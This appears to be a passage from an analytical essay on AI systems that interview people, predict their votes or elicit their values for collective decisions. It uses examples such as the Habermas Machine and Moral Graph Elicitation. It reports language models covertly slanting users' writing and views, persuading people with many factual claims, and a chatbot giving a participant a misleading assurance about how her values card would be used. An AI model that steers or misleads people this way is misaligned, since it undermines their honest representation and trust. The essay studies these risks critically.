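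Even then, the case for adapting the questions is weaker than it first looked. Su and colleagues cite a preregistered marketing study in which adaptive interviews also did no better than fixed questionnaires. They cite another study in which adaptive questions helped only when the interviewer could ask very few. This makes sense, because a long enough fixed list will cover most of what an adaptive interviewer would ask.

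### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people thought. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and saw no shift. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. However, nobody had judged the cases before the interview, only 30 people wrote paragraphs about the bread, and changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

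A larger experiment did find a shift, though with a writing assistant instead of an interviewer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

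People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their own opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Average answers differed from the control group's by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which researchers usually call small effects.

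Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose view the assistant contradicted, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who wrote quickly were more affected. But those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also wrote significantly different posts from the control group.

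In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, who also worked on the earlier experiment, used 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions to study how this happens. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them took up much of the effort that writers would otherwise have spent finding their own ideas. The writers still felt in full control because they could always change the text.

An interviewer usually doesn't write the person's answers, so the comparison with a writing assistant is limited. It applies more directly when the interviewer drafts an answer or asks the person to approve a rewording. The record of someone's opinion can also change when the opinion itself hasn't. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. In a study described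 in the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, models asked to improve posts on contested topics without changing their meaning still changed the positions, for instance in favour of gun control and against the death penalty. People may not correct such changes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), British writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs that a model had written for them.

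### AI interviewers and human interviewers

Studies that compare AI with human interviewers have mostly measured how much people say. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with either an AI interviewer or a trained but inexperienced human one. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text in total. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software used in this experiment, reports that the human interviewers got slightly more specific answers (an average of 3.8 against 3.5), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

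An interviewer can elicit more text without recording people's views more faithfully. The students discussed how they seek help at university, and nobody measured whether the interviewer had affected their views. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents' average rating of an AI interviewer's impartiality was above the midpoint of the scale. Such ratings are weak evidence of neutrality, since most participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment thought a deliberately slanted assistant was balanced.

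An interviewer can also misrecord a view without influencing it. *AI Telephone Surveying* reports that an early version of an AI telephone interviewer sometimes accepted an ambiguous answer and decided for itself which of the listed options the person meant.

### How far a conversation can move someone

Recent models can be very persuasive when told to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

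The AI moved participants about 13 points further towards its position than the control conversation did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

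The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more claims shifted people's views more, whether or not the claims were true.

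These models were told to persuade, so the 13 points do not show what a neutral interviewer would do. But they suggest that interviews are riskiest when the agent makes many claims, rather than just asking the resident why she opposes the charge. If it first explains how a £60 monthly cap would work, what the charge would pay for and what other cities have done, its choice of facts could change her opinion a lot.

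The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If an interview shifts the resident's view for only a few weeks but the system stores her answers, her AI representative will keep arguing for a position she has dropped.

### Human interviewers and questionnaires steer too

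Defenders of AI interviewers can reply that no way of asking is neutral. The order of questions in a fixed questionnaire can change people's answers, as it did in the one about communist reporters. Human interviewers can influence answers by nodding, frowning and choosing what to follow up. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that small talk, humour and accent may affect answers. The fair comparison for an AI interviewer is therefore the interviewer or form the city would otherwise use.

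This is right, but the kinds of steering differ. A questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, so a critic can read it and point out a leading one. An adaptive interviewer asks each resident different questions, so a bias may become visible only across hundreds of transcripts. Human interviewers are biased too, but if the city hires 50 of them, some of their biases will cancel out, whereas a single model interviewing every resident repeats the same bias each time. Using several models may not solve this, since OII reports that different models shifted posts in similar directions.

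### How to measure the shift

Researchers could measure the effect of an interview by asking people to rate the driving charge before and after it, and comparing their change with that of a control group interviewed about something else. However, the first rating may influence the second, because people may stick to a view once they have stated it. Jakesch and colleagues left out the first rating for that reason. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought before, but the assistant had shifted those answers too. A better solution is to ask a random half of the participants beforehand and check whether this affects their final ratings.

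A second experiment would vary the interviewer. One version could ask its first follow-up questions about what the charge costs people, and another about the air outside schools. Participants would be assigned at random, and everyone would fill in the same short form at the end. Any difference between the groups' final ratings would come from the choice of questions. Adding a fixed questionnaire and a human interviewer would test the defenders' reply directly. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) reports a study of a suitable size, in which five AI interviewers each covered the same three topics, with 450 people in total.

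Such experiments need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size Jakesch and colleagues found, researchers need roughly 390 people in each of two groups. With 41 people in total, as in Guven and colleagues' experiment, they could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so researchers should look at how much each person's rating changed. Some change is normal, and the control group shows how much. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the interview had a lasting effect. If many residents return to their first ratings, the system should ask them again before their agents speak for them.

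## Turning written opinions into predicted votes

A system can also ask each person for one written paragraph instead of an interview, and use a model to predict how they would vote on texts they have never seen. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, a mediator from Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. To write something that all participants can endorse, it has to estimate what each of them would accept. An AI representative has to make the same kind of estimate for the person it represents.

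### From five opinions to one statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Participants usually worked online in groups of five and spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They first rated how far they agreed with a position on each question. Then they had five minutes per question to write their opinion, and wrote 65 words on average.

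A language model turned the group's opinions into 16 candidate statements. It had been trained on the opinions of earlier groups and on statements that people had rated highly. A second, much smaller model took one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and estimated how much that participant would agree with it. Tessler and colleagues had trained this model on earlier participants' rankings. The system used its scores to predict how each person would rank all 16 statements, then counted these rankings like ballots and kept the winner.

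The system ran this simulated election several times, so participants had several winners to rate and rank themselves. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the top statement, and the system used the critiques to draft and select revised statements. Participants ranked those too, then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. They never spoke to each other, which resembles caucus mediation, where a human mediator meets each side in private.

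### Counting the rankings

The system counts rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Suppose seven residents rank three statements about the driving charge. Statement A would exempt shifts that start before six, B would charge everyone but pay for a night bus, and C would scrap the charge.

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
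|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 5 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 2, but C beats A by 4 to 3. Whichever statement wins, a majority would prefer one of the others.

The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, each only as strong as its weakest link. A beats B and B beats C, both with 5 votes, so A's chain to C has a strength of 5. C beats A with only 4 votes, so A ranks ahead of C. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 5, while B's chain back to A through C has a strength of 4. A therefore ranks ahead of both and wins.

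A language model that writes 16 statements will probably produce some near-copies, which would distort a simple count of first choices. In the example, A leads that count by 3 to 2 to 2. If the model had written two almost identical versions of A, A's three votes might split 2 to 1, and neither version would lead. Under the Schulze method, both versions would still beat B by 5 to 2, and one of them would win. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that near-copies don't distort in this way, a property voting theorists call independence of clones.

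### What the system stores about a person

The stored representation of a participant is her paragraph plus a model that can score any new text against it. Together they work as a function:

predicted approval = f(her paragraph, a new statement)

A participant writes her paragraph once, and the system can then predict her response to any number of statements without asking her again. Unlike an interview summary, the function f gives an answer on every subject, including those she never mentioned. But f is the same for all participants, so only her paragraph distinguishes her from the others. On subjects it doesn't cover, the score can only reflect how earlier participants who wrote similar things ranked similar statements.

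The predictions seem to contribute a lot. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that when the team removed parts of the system, the simulated election mattered most for how strongly groups endorsed the statements. This doesn't prove that the model captured much about individuals, because a model that could only identify statements most people like would also have helped.

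The Habermas Machine lets people vote for themselves at the end, which is an important safeguard. A wrong prediction may keep a good statement from reaching the resident, but she still casts her own vote. Other systems delegate more of the process to agents. Some train agents to write a participant's critiques, and on the Habermolt platform, agents write and rank the statements.

### How the groups responded

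To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues divided 439 participants into 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs and could not revise their statements after critiques, so a professional might have done better.

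The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, which suggests that people weren't simply favouring text they had put more work into.

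The researchers measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one switch for every five groups. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

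Participants said that their view had not changed in 60% of rounds, but in 67% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Both must therefore have happened in at least a quarter of rounds. The statement may have expressed a person's view better than she had managed in five minutes, or her view may have changed without her noticing, as happened to many people who wrote with a slanted assistant. Under the endorsement account of elicitation, both cases are successes, provided that she read the statement carefully.

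To check how the statements treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues used software that places each text on a line between "yes" and "no" on the question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which is more than their share of the group. But this method measures only which way a statement leans, so a statement on the driving charge could have exactly the right lean and still leave out the five o'clock shift.

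People's own positions moved the other way, more often toward the majority. Among groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

The team repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other traits. Agreement rose again, and on some issues people in separate groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. If the model's own bias had caused this, groups that saw more slanted statements should have shifted further. The estimated effect was in that direction, but it was small and could easily have been due to chance. A large bias is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is possible.

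### Several statements instead of one

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that suits everyone in a group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) also predicts votes, but uses them to choose a slate, a small set of statements that together represent a population. Each statement represents an equal share of it, and the statements may contradict each other.

The method uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a discriminative query, the model has to predict how highly one person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it gets a group of people and a number r, and has to write a new statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. With 100 people and five places on the slate, r is 20. The method assigns the resulting statement to the 20 people who should like it most, then repeats the process with the other 80 until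 everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that this process protects any sufficiently large group with a shared view, as long as the model answers every query perfectly. Suppose 20 of the 100 people would all rate some statement "excellent", even one nobody has written yet. The process assigns at least one of them a statement she rates at least as highly.

The proof depends on the first of the 20 to receive a statement. All 20 were still waiting then, so the method could have picked the statement they share. If it picked a different one, 20 people, including that first person, must have rated it at least as highly. The guarantee is fairly weak because it covers only one of the 20 and doesn't apply to a group of 19.

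In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion, where Americans are unlikely to agree on one statement. They asked 100 US residents to answer several open questions, summarise their position and rate five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their view. People typically spent 26 minutes on the survey, so the model, GPT-4o, had much more information than a 65-word opinion provides.

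To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it from the rest of her answers. It was off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. When the two ratings came from different people judging the same statement, it was right 83.3% of the time, so it was picking up differences between people as well as the general popularity of statements. Most of its mistakes involved ratings only one point apart. Such mistakes could be more common with the Habermas Machine's candidate statements, which all try to reconcile the same five opinions and are probably much closer to each other than the examples in the abortion survey.

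The final slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Fish and colleagues showed the slate to another 100 US residents and matched 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

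However, GPT-4o did almost as well when the researchers gave it all the survey responses and asked for five statements. That slate scored 78 out of 100, with an average rating of 5.15 compared with 5.31. The experiment shows that five statements can cover most of the range of American opinion on abortion. But the people who rated the slates hadn't written the opinions behind them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the people whose votes GPT-4o predicted would have agreed with those predictions.

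### What happens when the predictions are wrong

The original proof assumes perfect answers, which no language model gives. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out how much of the guarantee still holds when answers are only approximately right. They also cap the slate's total word count instead of its number of statements, so larger groups get more space.

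Suppose that predicted ratings are never off by more than β points, and that the statements the model writes win at least a share γ of the support that the best possible statement would get. If the model makes no other errors, a group can be sure of protection only if

- it is 1/γ times as large as before, and
- every member's assigned statement falls more than 2β points short of the rating they would all give to the shared one.

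If β is 1 and γ is 0.8, the group of 20 has to grow to 25, and a gap of one or two points no longer counts. Boehmer and colleagues show that no other method can guarantee a gap smaller than 2β in every case. The limit β applies to the worst prediction, not the average one. On a scale from 0 to 6, a β of 3 would make the guarantee meaningless, because no gap can exceed six points. In their simulations, the method did much better than the worst case.

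They also built a working version, called PROSE, which needs only ordinary text about each person. They tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on the comments of 41 people about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE got higher average ratings than four simpler methods on all four datasets, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. But the ratings came from GPT-4o, which had also written the statements. On reviews of an obesity drug, PROSE was not significantly better than a prompt that gave GPT-4o the topic but no reviews.

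To make the evaluation fairer, Boehmer and colleagues used a different prompt for the final ratings than the one inside PROSE. The same model estimated the same people's opinions of the same statements with both prompts, but the two sets of estimates had a relatively low correlation. If a person's predicted vote depends this much on the prompt, at least one of the prompts produces poor estimates of what she thinks.

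### What a paragraph leaves open

Suppose the resident has five minutes and writes, "I'm against the charge. Cleaners start at five, before the first bus, and £12 is an hour's pay." Her comment fits two rankings of the options. She may prefer an exemption to scrapping the charge, because she worries about the air outside her daughter's school, or she may want to scrap it, because she thinks £12 is too much for anyone. Her comment doesn't show which she prefers, so a better model would not help. If most opponents of such charges want to scrap them, the model will probably predict that she does too.

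A participant may not have a full ranking to predict. Few people could say which of 16 similar statements they like ninth best, and someone who ranked them all might order them differently a week later. Fish and colleagues note that an earlier project on consensus statements, a forerunner of the Habermas Machine, excluded a third of its participants because their ratings were too inconsistent. Any report of accuracy for predicted votes should also include test-retest agreement, which measures how consistently people give the same answers when asked again.

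Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that no model will predict preferences perfectly. They worry more about errors that disproportionately affect some people, such as those who struggle to put their views into words or don't write standard English. Counting the votes fairly can't make up for these errors. A cleaner who writes two clumsy sentences gets one vote, just like a shopkeeper who writes fluently, but her predicted vote is more likely to go to the wrong statement.

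They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a further question when a prediction is uncertain. The further question would bring back a short interview, but only for people whose paragraph was not enough to predict their ranking. Both ideas seem sensible, though the 2024 experiments included neither. They also warn that people could learn to exaggerate their opinions to move the statement toward their own views.

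### Vague statements and hidden disagreement

Systems that reward approval may reward vague wording. The resident, the shopkeeper and a keen cyclist could all approve of "The city should cut traffic in a way that is fair to working people." A model could predict all three votes correctly, and the city still wouldn't know whether to exempt early-shift workers. Better predictions might even make statements vaguer by helping the system find wording that offends nobody.

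The strength of this pressure depends on how the system counts approval. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and a slate with room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that she rates 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate two bland statements 2. If the system adds up each person's ratings for the whole slate, the bland pair wins, because it gives each of them 4 points instead of 3. Fish and colleagues count only each person's rating of the one statement assigned to her, so their rule picks the specific pair. A system that has to produce a single statement can't assign different statements to different people.

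In the comparison with human mediators, 155 outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators' statements, which is some evidence that they were not empty. But those groups were small, and the 2026 paper concedes that optimising for approval in much larger ones might produce short, bland texts. It proposes merging statements in stages instead. A thousand people could form 100 groups of ten, and the machine would then merge the groups' statements ten at a time. People could read the text at every stage and see where a reason disappeared, but each merger could also lose one. A simpler test would be to ask everyone who approved a statement to vote on two concrete policies that both fit it. A split vote would show that the statement had only covered up their disagreement.

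Some critics object to the goal of consensus. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has argued that conflict is a permanent part of democracy and that every consensus excludes someone. On this view, a machine that turns five opinions into one makes a dispute look settled when one side has lost.

Tessler and colleagues replied that a group statement can report a range of opinions rather than a single view. People may also endorse it because they think the process was fair, without agreeing with every word. In 2026 they added that common ground can mean what people accept for the sake of a discussion, and that a useful statement might record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another.

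This answers the objection if the machine actually writes such statements. But the scoring model learned to predict how much people would agree with a text, and its score doesn't favour a text that describes a dispute over one that omits it. A slate of opposing statements handles the problem better, at least for groups large enough to be represented on it.

### Is it still deliberation?

Participants in these experiments never met, so they couldn't ask one another questions, and nobody had to answer the resident's objection in person. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that caucus mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, and in 2026 they add trust and empathy to the list. The virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. The machine cannot check facts, so its statement may be badly informed if the participants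 are.

Privacy does, however, let people say what they think without worrying how others will judge them. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result, and almost none felt pressured to adopt a particular view. The paper also points out that a decision affects many people who would never get to deliberate in person, and that software could include more of them.

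This probably counts as deliberation, though only in a thin form, under the minimal definition of weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests. The participants read a text that drew on other people's reasons, wrote down what was wrong with it and judged the new version. They did this themselves, which fits Enríquez and colleagues' view that AI should support people's judgement without replacing it. The case for calling it deliberation depends largely on the critiques, and would be weaker if a model predicted those as well.

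## Asking for values instead of positions

Systems such as the Habermas Machine start from people's positions and look for wording that suits them all. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start instead from what people pay attention to when they choose. They developed their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, with OpenAI funding to work out how a single chatbot that talks to everyone should answer contentious questions. They did not design it for AI representatives, but its first half is an interview about the reasons behind a position, and an agent needs those reasons to respond to a new proposal.

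### From a slogan to a card

Each participant picks one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. The messages come from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and someone who asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The participant then writes what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, often beginning with a rule or a slogan.

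A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. It can also ask what good the rule protects, or ask for a story from the participant's own life. If neither helps, it asks about someone the participant admires and what that person would notice.

The model uses the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to attend to. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion belongs on a card, because it reflects something she cherishes. Participants can ask for changes to the card, and 97% of them ended up with a card.

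The list makes words like "honesty" more specific. One card on honesty directs attention to doubts about the evidence, another to ways the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to the speaker. Three people who all say they value honesty could therefore have different cards.

### A card for the resident

Suppose the resident opens with "No to the driving charge" and, when the chatbot asks what she pays attention to, talks about her years as a cleaner and the air outside her daughter's school. Her card might look like this:

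> **Fair burdens.** Check that a rule does not fall hardest on those with the least choice.
> - PEOPLE whose working hours leave them no other way to travel
> - COSTS counted in hours of pay
> - CHANCES to spare these people without giving up the aim
> - CHILDREN who breathe the air on busy streets

When another agent proposes a monthly cap of £60, the resident's agent can use the second line to point out that the cap removes much of the burden. A cleaner who drives in on 21 days a month would pay £60, or about five hours' wages, instead of £252, or about 21 hours' wages. The agent would still be guessing whether the resident finds five hours' pay acceptable.

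The card also leaves out her position. A neighbour who supports the charge because it would fund a night bus could approve the same card. Her objection depends on the fact that no bus runs before five, but the chatbot will drop that fact if it applies the definition strictly, because it is a practical detail like the restaurant's opening hours. An agent that speaks for her therefore needs her position and the facts behind it as well as the card.

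### How the graph ranks values

In the second half of the method, participants compare values. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context, such as "when motivation is an issue". In one story, the narrator relies on discipline and ends up exhausted, then gets absorbed in astronomy and realises that curiosity works better. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person in each has become wiser.

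Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. A may clarify what was important about B, or balance it with another concern. If most participants agree that moving from B to A is a gain in wisdom, the system draws an arrow from B to A and labels it with the context. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

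To find the best card for a context, the system uses PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of a card v is

score(v) = (1 − d) / n + d × Σ score(u) / out(u)

n is the number of cards, d is usually 0.85, and the sum runs over every card u with an arrow to v. out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, so a card with several outgoing arrows divides its influence among them.

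Suppose three cards each have a single arrow to "Fair burdens", which has a single arrow to a card called "Shared streets". If the first three cards have a score of 1 each, "Fair burdens" gets 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and "Shared streets" gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. "Shared streets" wins even though it has only one incoming arrow and "Fair burdens" has three, because 85% of the score for "Fair burdens" is added to its own. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to finding a candidate for an unusual job by following referrals instead of holding a vote. This method can rank a rare insight first, but one badly judged comparison can also change the winner.

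There is some evidence that the ranking favours the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more comparisons came in but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one card on one topic, and it came from 22% of those conversations.

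To answer a user, a model describes the current context in a few words, finds arrows with a similar label and retrieves the highest-ranked card. The list on the card guides the reply. If the context changes during the conversation, for example when a parent who asked for advice becomes overwhelmed, the model switches to another card.

Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this by prompting GPT-4 and left training a model on the graph for later. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a small follow-up grant to fine-tune an open-source model with synthetic data. A graph built from synthetic data would no longer record what particular people said. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) present the moral graph as one of several "thick models of value", which represent values together with their structure and justification. They describe the field as "still mostly theoretical"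 and ask whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an agent's behaviour.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

The trial involved 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes, and the result was a graph of 85 cards and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% had learned something about other people's values.

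Participants also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of those asked, 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this figure as the share who endorsed the wiser card over their own, and Edelman and colleagues later describe it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. Both descriptions are stronger than the result, because a participant could accept her card's position without preferring the card above it, and seeing two neighbouring cards was not enough for her to judge the whole graph.

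The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first report on the trial, breaks the results down by party. Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did, and more of them found that the process clarified their thinking. Democrats gained more respect for the other participants than Republicans did. The two groups proposed slightly different values, but in many cases a Republican and a Democrat who had chosen different cards agreed that a third card was wiser than both.

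This agreement was about how a chatbot should talk to a girl considering an abortion. As the Meaning Alignment Institute points out, participants still disagreed about abortion itself. People on both sides can want her to have wise mentors. Residents could likewise agree on every card and still disagree about the driving charge.

The cards may also appeal partly because they are general. When participants chose cards that would be wise to apply to their own scenario, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for it and 38.3% of those written for the other two scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but one would also expect this result if many of the cards were too broad to belong to any particular situation.

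For comparison, they ran two trials of Collective Constitutional AI, in which people propose and vote on short rules for a chatbot. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. This may be partly because its participants spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer, which most people probably enjoy more than voting on a list of comments.

### Values and preferences

The case for asking about values holds without these ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference contains too little information to represent what someone cares about. Mathematically, it only ranks two options and, like the word "oppose", leaves out the reasons.

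On one account, people construct preferences from reasons and values in three stages. They evaluate the options by each concern separately, weigh the concerns against each other where they can, and then decide. For example, a resident might judge that a proposed charge would be bad for cleaners but good for the air, give more weight to the effect on cleaners, and oppose the charge.

Sometimes the second stage fails. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. A system that asks her to rank them will get an answer, but the answer won't show that she could not decide.

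Klingefjord and colleagues go further and define a value as a way of paying attention. On this view, much political disagreement is illusory, because people defend opposing slogans to protect things they would all recognise as worth attending to. Two points in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument suggest that a values card doesn't fully achieve what Klingefjord and colleagues intend.

A card covers only the first of their three stages. The resident's card lists both cleaners and children but gives them no weights. The moral graph's weights come from other participants. A chatbot for everyone may need such weights, but an agent that speaks for her would be replacing her judgement with theirs by using them.

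They also warn against treating values as simple features you can read off a situation. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do. Two people can attend to the same cleaners and the same £12 and still disagree about whether the charge is fair.

They themselves conclude that AI systems should follow standards that the affected people have agreed on for a particular role, such as that of a good assistant. An agent that speaks for the resident might then have duties like an advocate's. It could use the card to explain her reasons, but would have to ask her before accepting a compromise.

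### Approving a card that a machine wrote

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full interview, which shows that a participant's approval can mean very little. A Christian participant wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and had been scared, and that she had since learned to think of others. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

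She accepted it on condition that the user was a Christian, because encouraging people in other faiths would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asked if she was satisfied, and she said no. It then asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

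The assurance was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted a single model to work across ideologies and cultures. The card also mentioned feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had not brought up, and left out her fear and her concern for others. Yet Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success.

When the software judged that a participant's new card matched one from another person's interview, it showed the participant the existing card, and 95% said the existing card represented them well. The matching may have been very good, or people may approve such cards easily.

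In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A model drew a map of each person's topics and concerns from the chats, and eighteen people later agreed that theirs was accurate. In a separate blind test, they compared two charts of their values, and fifteen preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers to the one the model had inferred from the chats. These results don't contradict each other, because the map and the charts show different things. But people may well approve a description of themselves when they see it alone and prefer a different one when they can compare.

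The same participants rated how much answers a model had written in their name sounded like them, on a scale from 1 to 6. On the question of community or individual freedom, answers based on their chats averaged 4.95, while answers written to express the opposite of their values still averaged 3.10. On personal questions they had chosen themselves, the opposite answers averaged only 2.27, so people seem to recognize answers that misrepresent them more easily when the question is specific.

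One reply is that a person can recognise a thought she could not have put into words. The resident may never have used the phrase "costs counted in hours of pay", but it may still be exactly what she means. In the 2023 report, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. On the endorsement account, elicitation succeeds if she reads a card carefully and accepts it, whoever wrote it.

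Edelman and colleagues add that even a questionnaire's author needs some theory of what people care about to choose the questions. This is true, and a card at least lets the resident read the model's interpretation. But they also warn that when people develop a text in a long dialogue with a model, it becomes hard to tell their own views from suggestions they accepted. They direct this warning at unstructured text, but a card, though more structured, comes out of the same kind of dialogue.

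The approval ratings are good evidence that the cards seldom contained anything participants would indignantly reject, but they don't show that a card was specific to the person or included what mattered most to her. No one in the trial had used a model that followed the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

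A stricter test would mix the resident's card with four others from the same discussion and ask her a week later which one is hers. She would be right one time in five by guessing. Researchers could also use the card to predict her decisions. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a study of this kind, in which people played a role-playing game about privacy. A few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for half off at a café. The researchers then compared the answers with a model's predictions.

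### Who decides what is wiser

An arrow in the graph depends on a majority judgement. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants judge whether a change of value would be a gain for the person who makes it, rather than voting for the value they like best, and that they can place another value above their own. The new value also counts as "wiser" only if it covers what was important about the old one.

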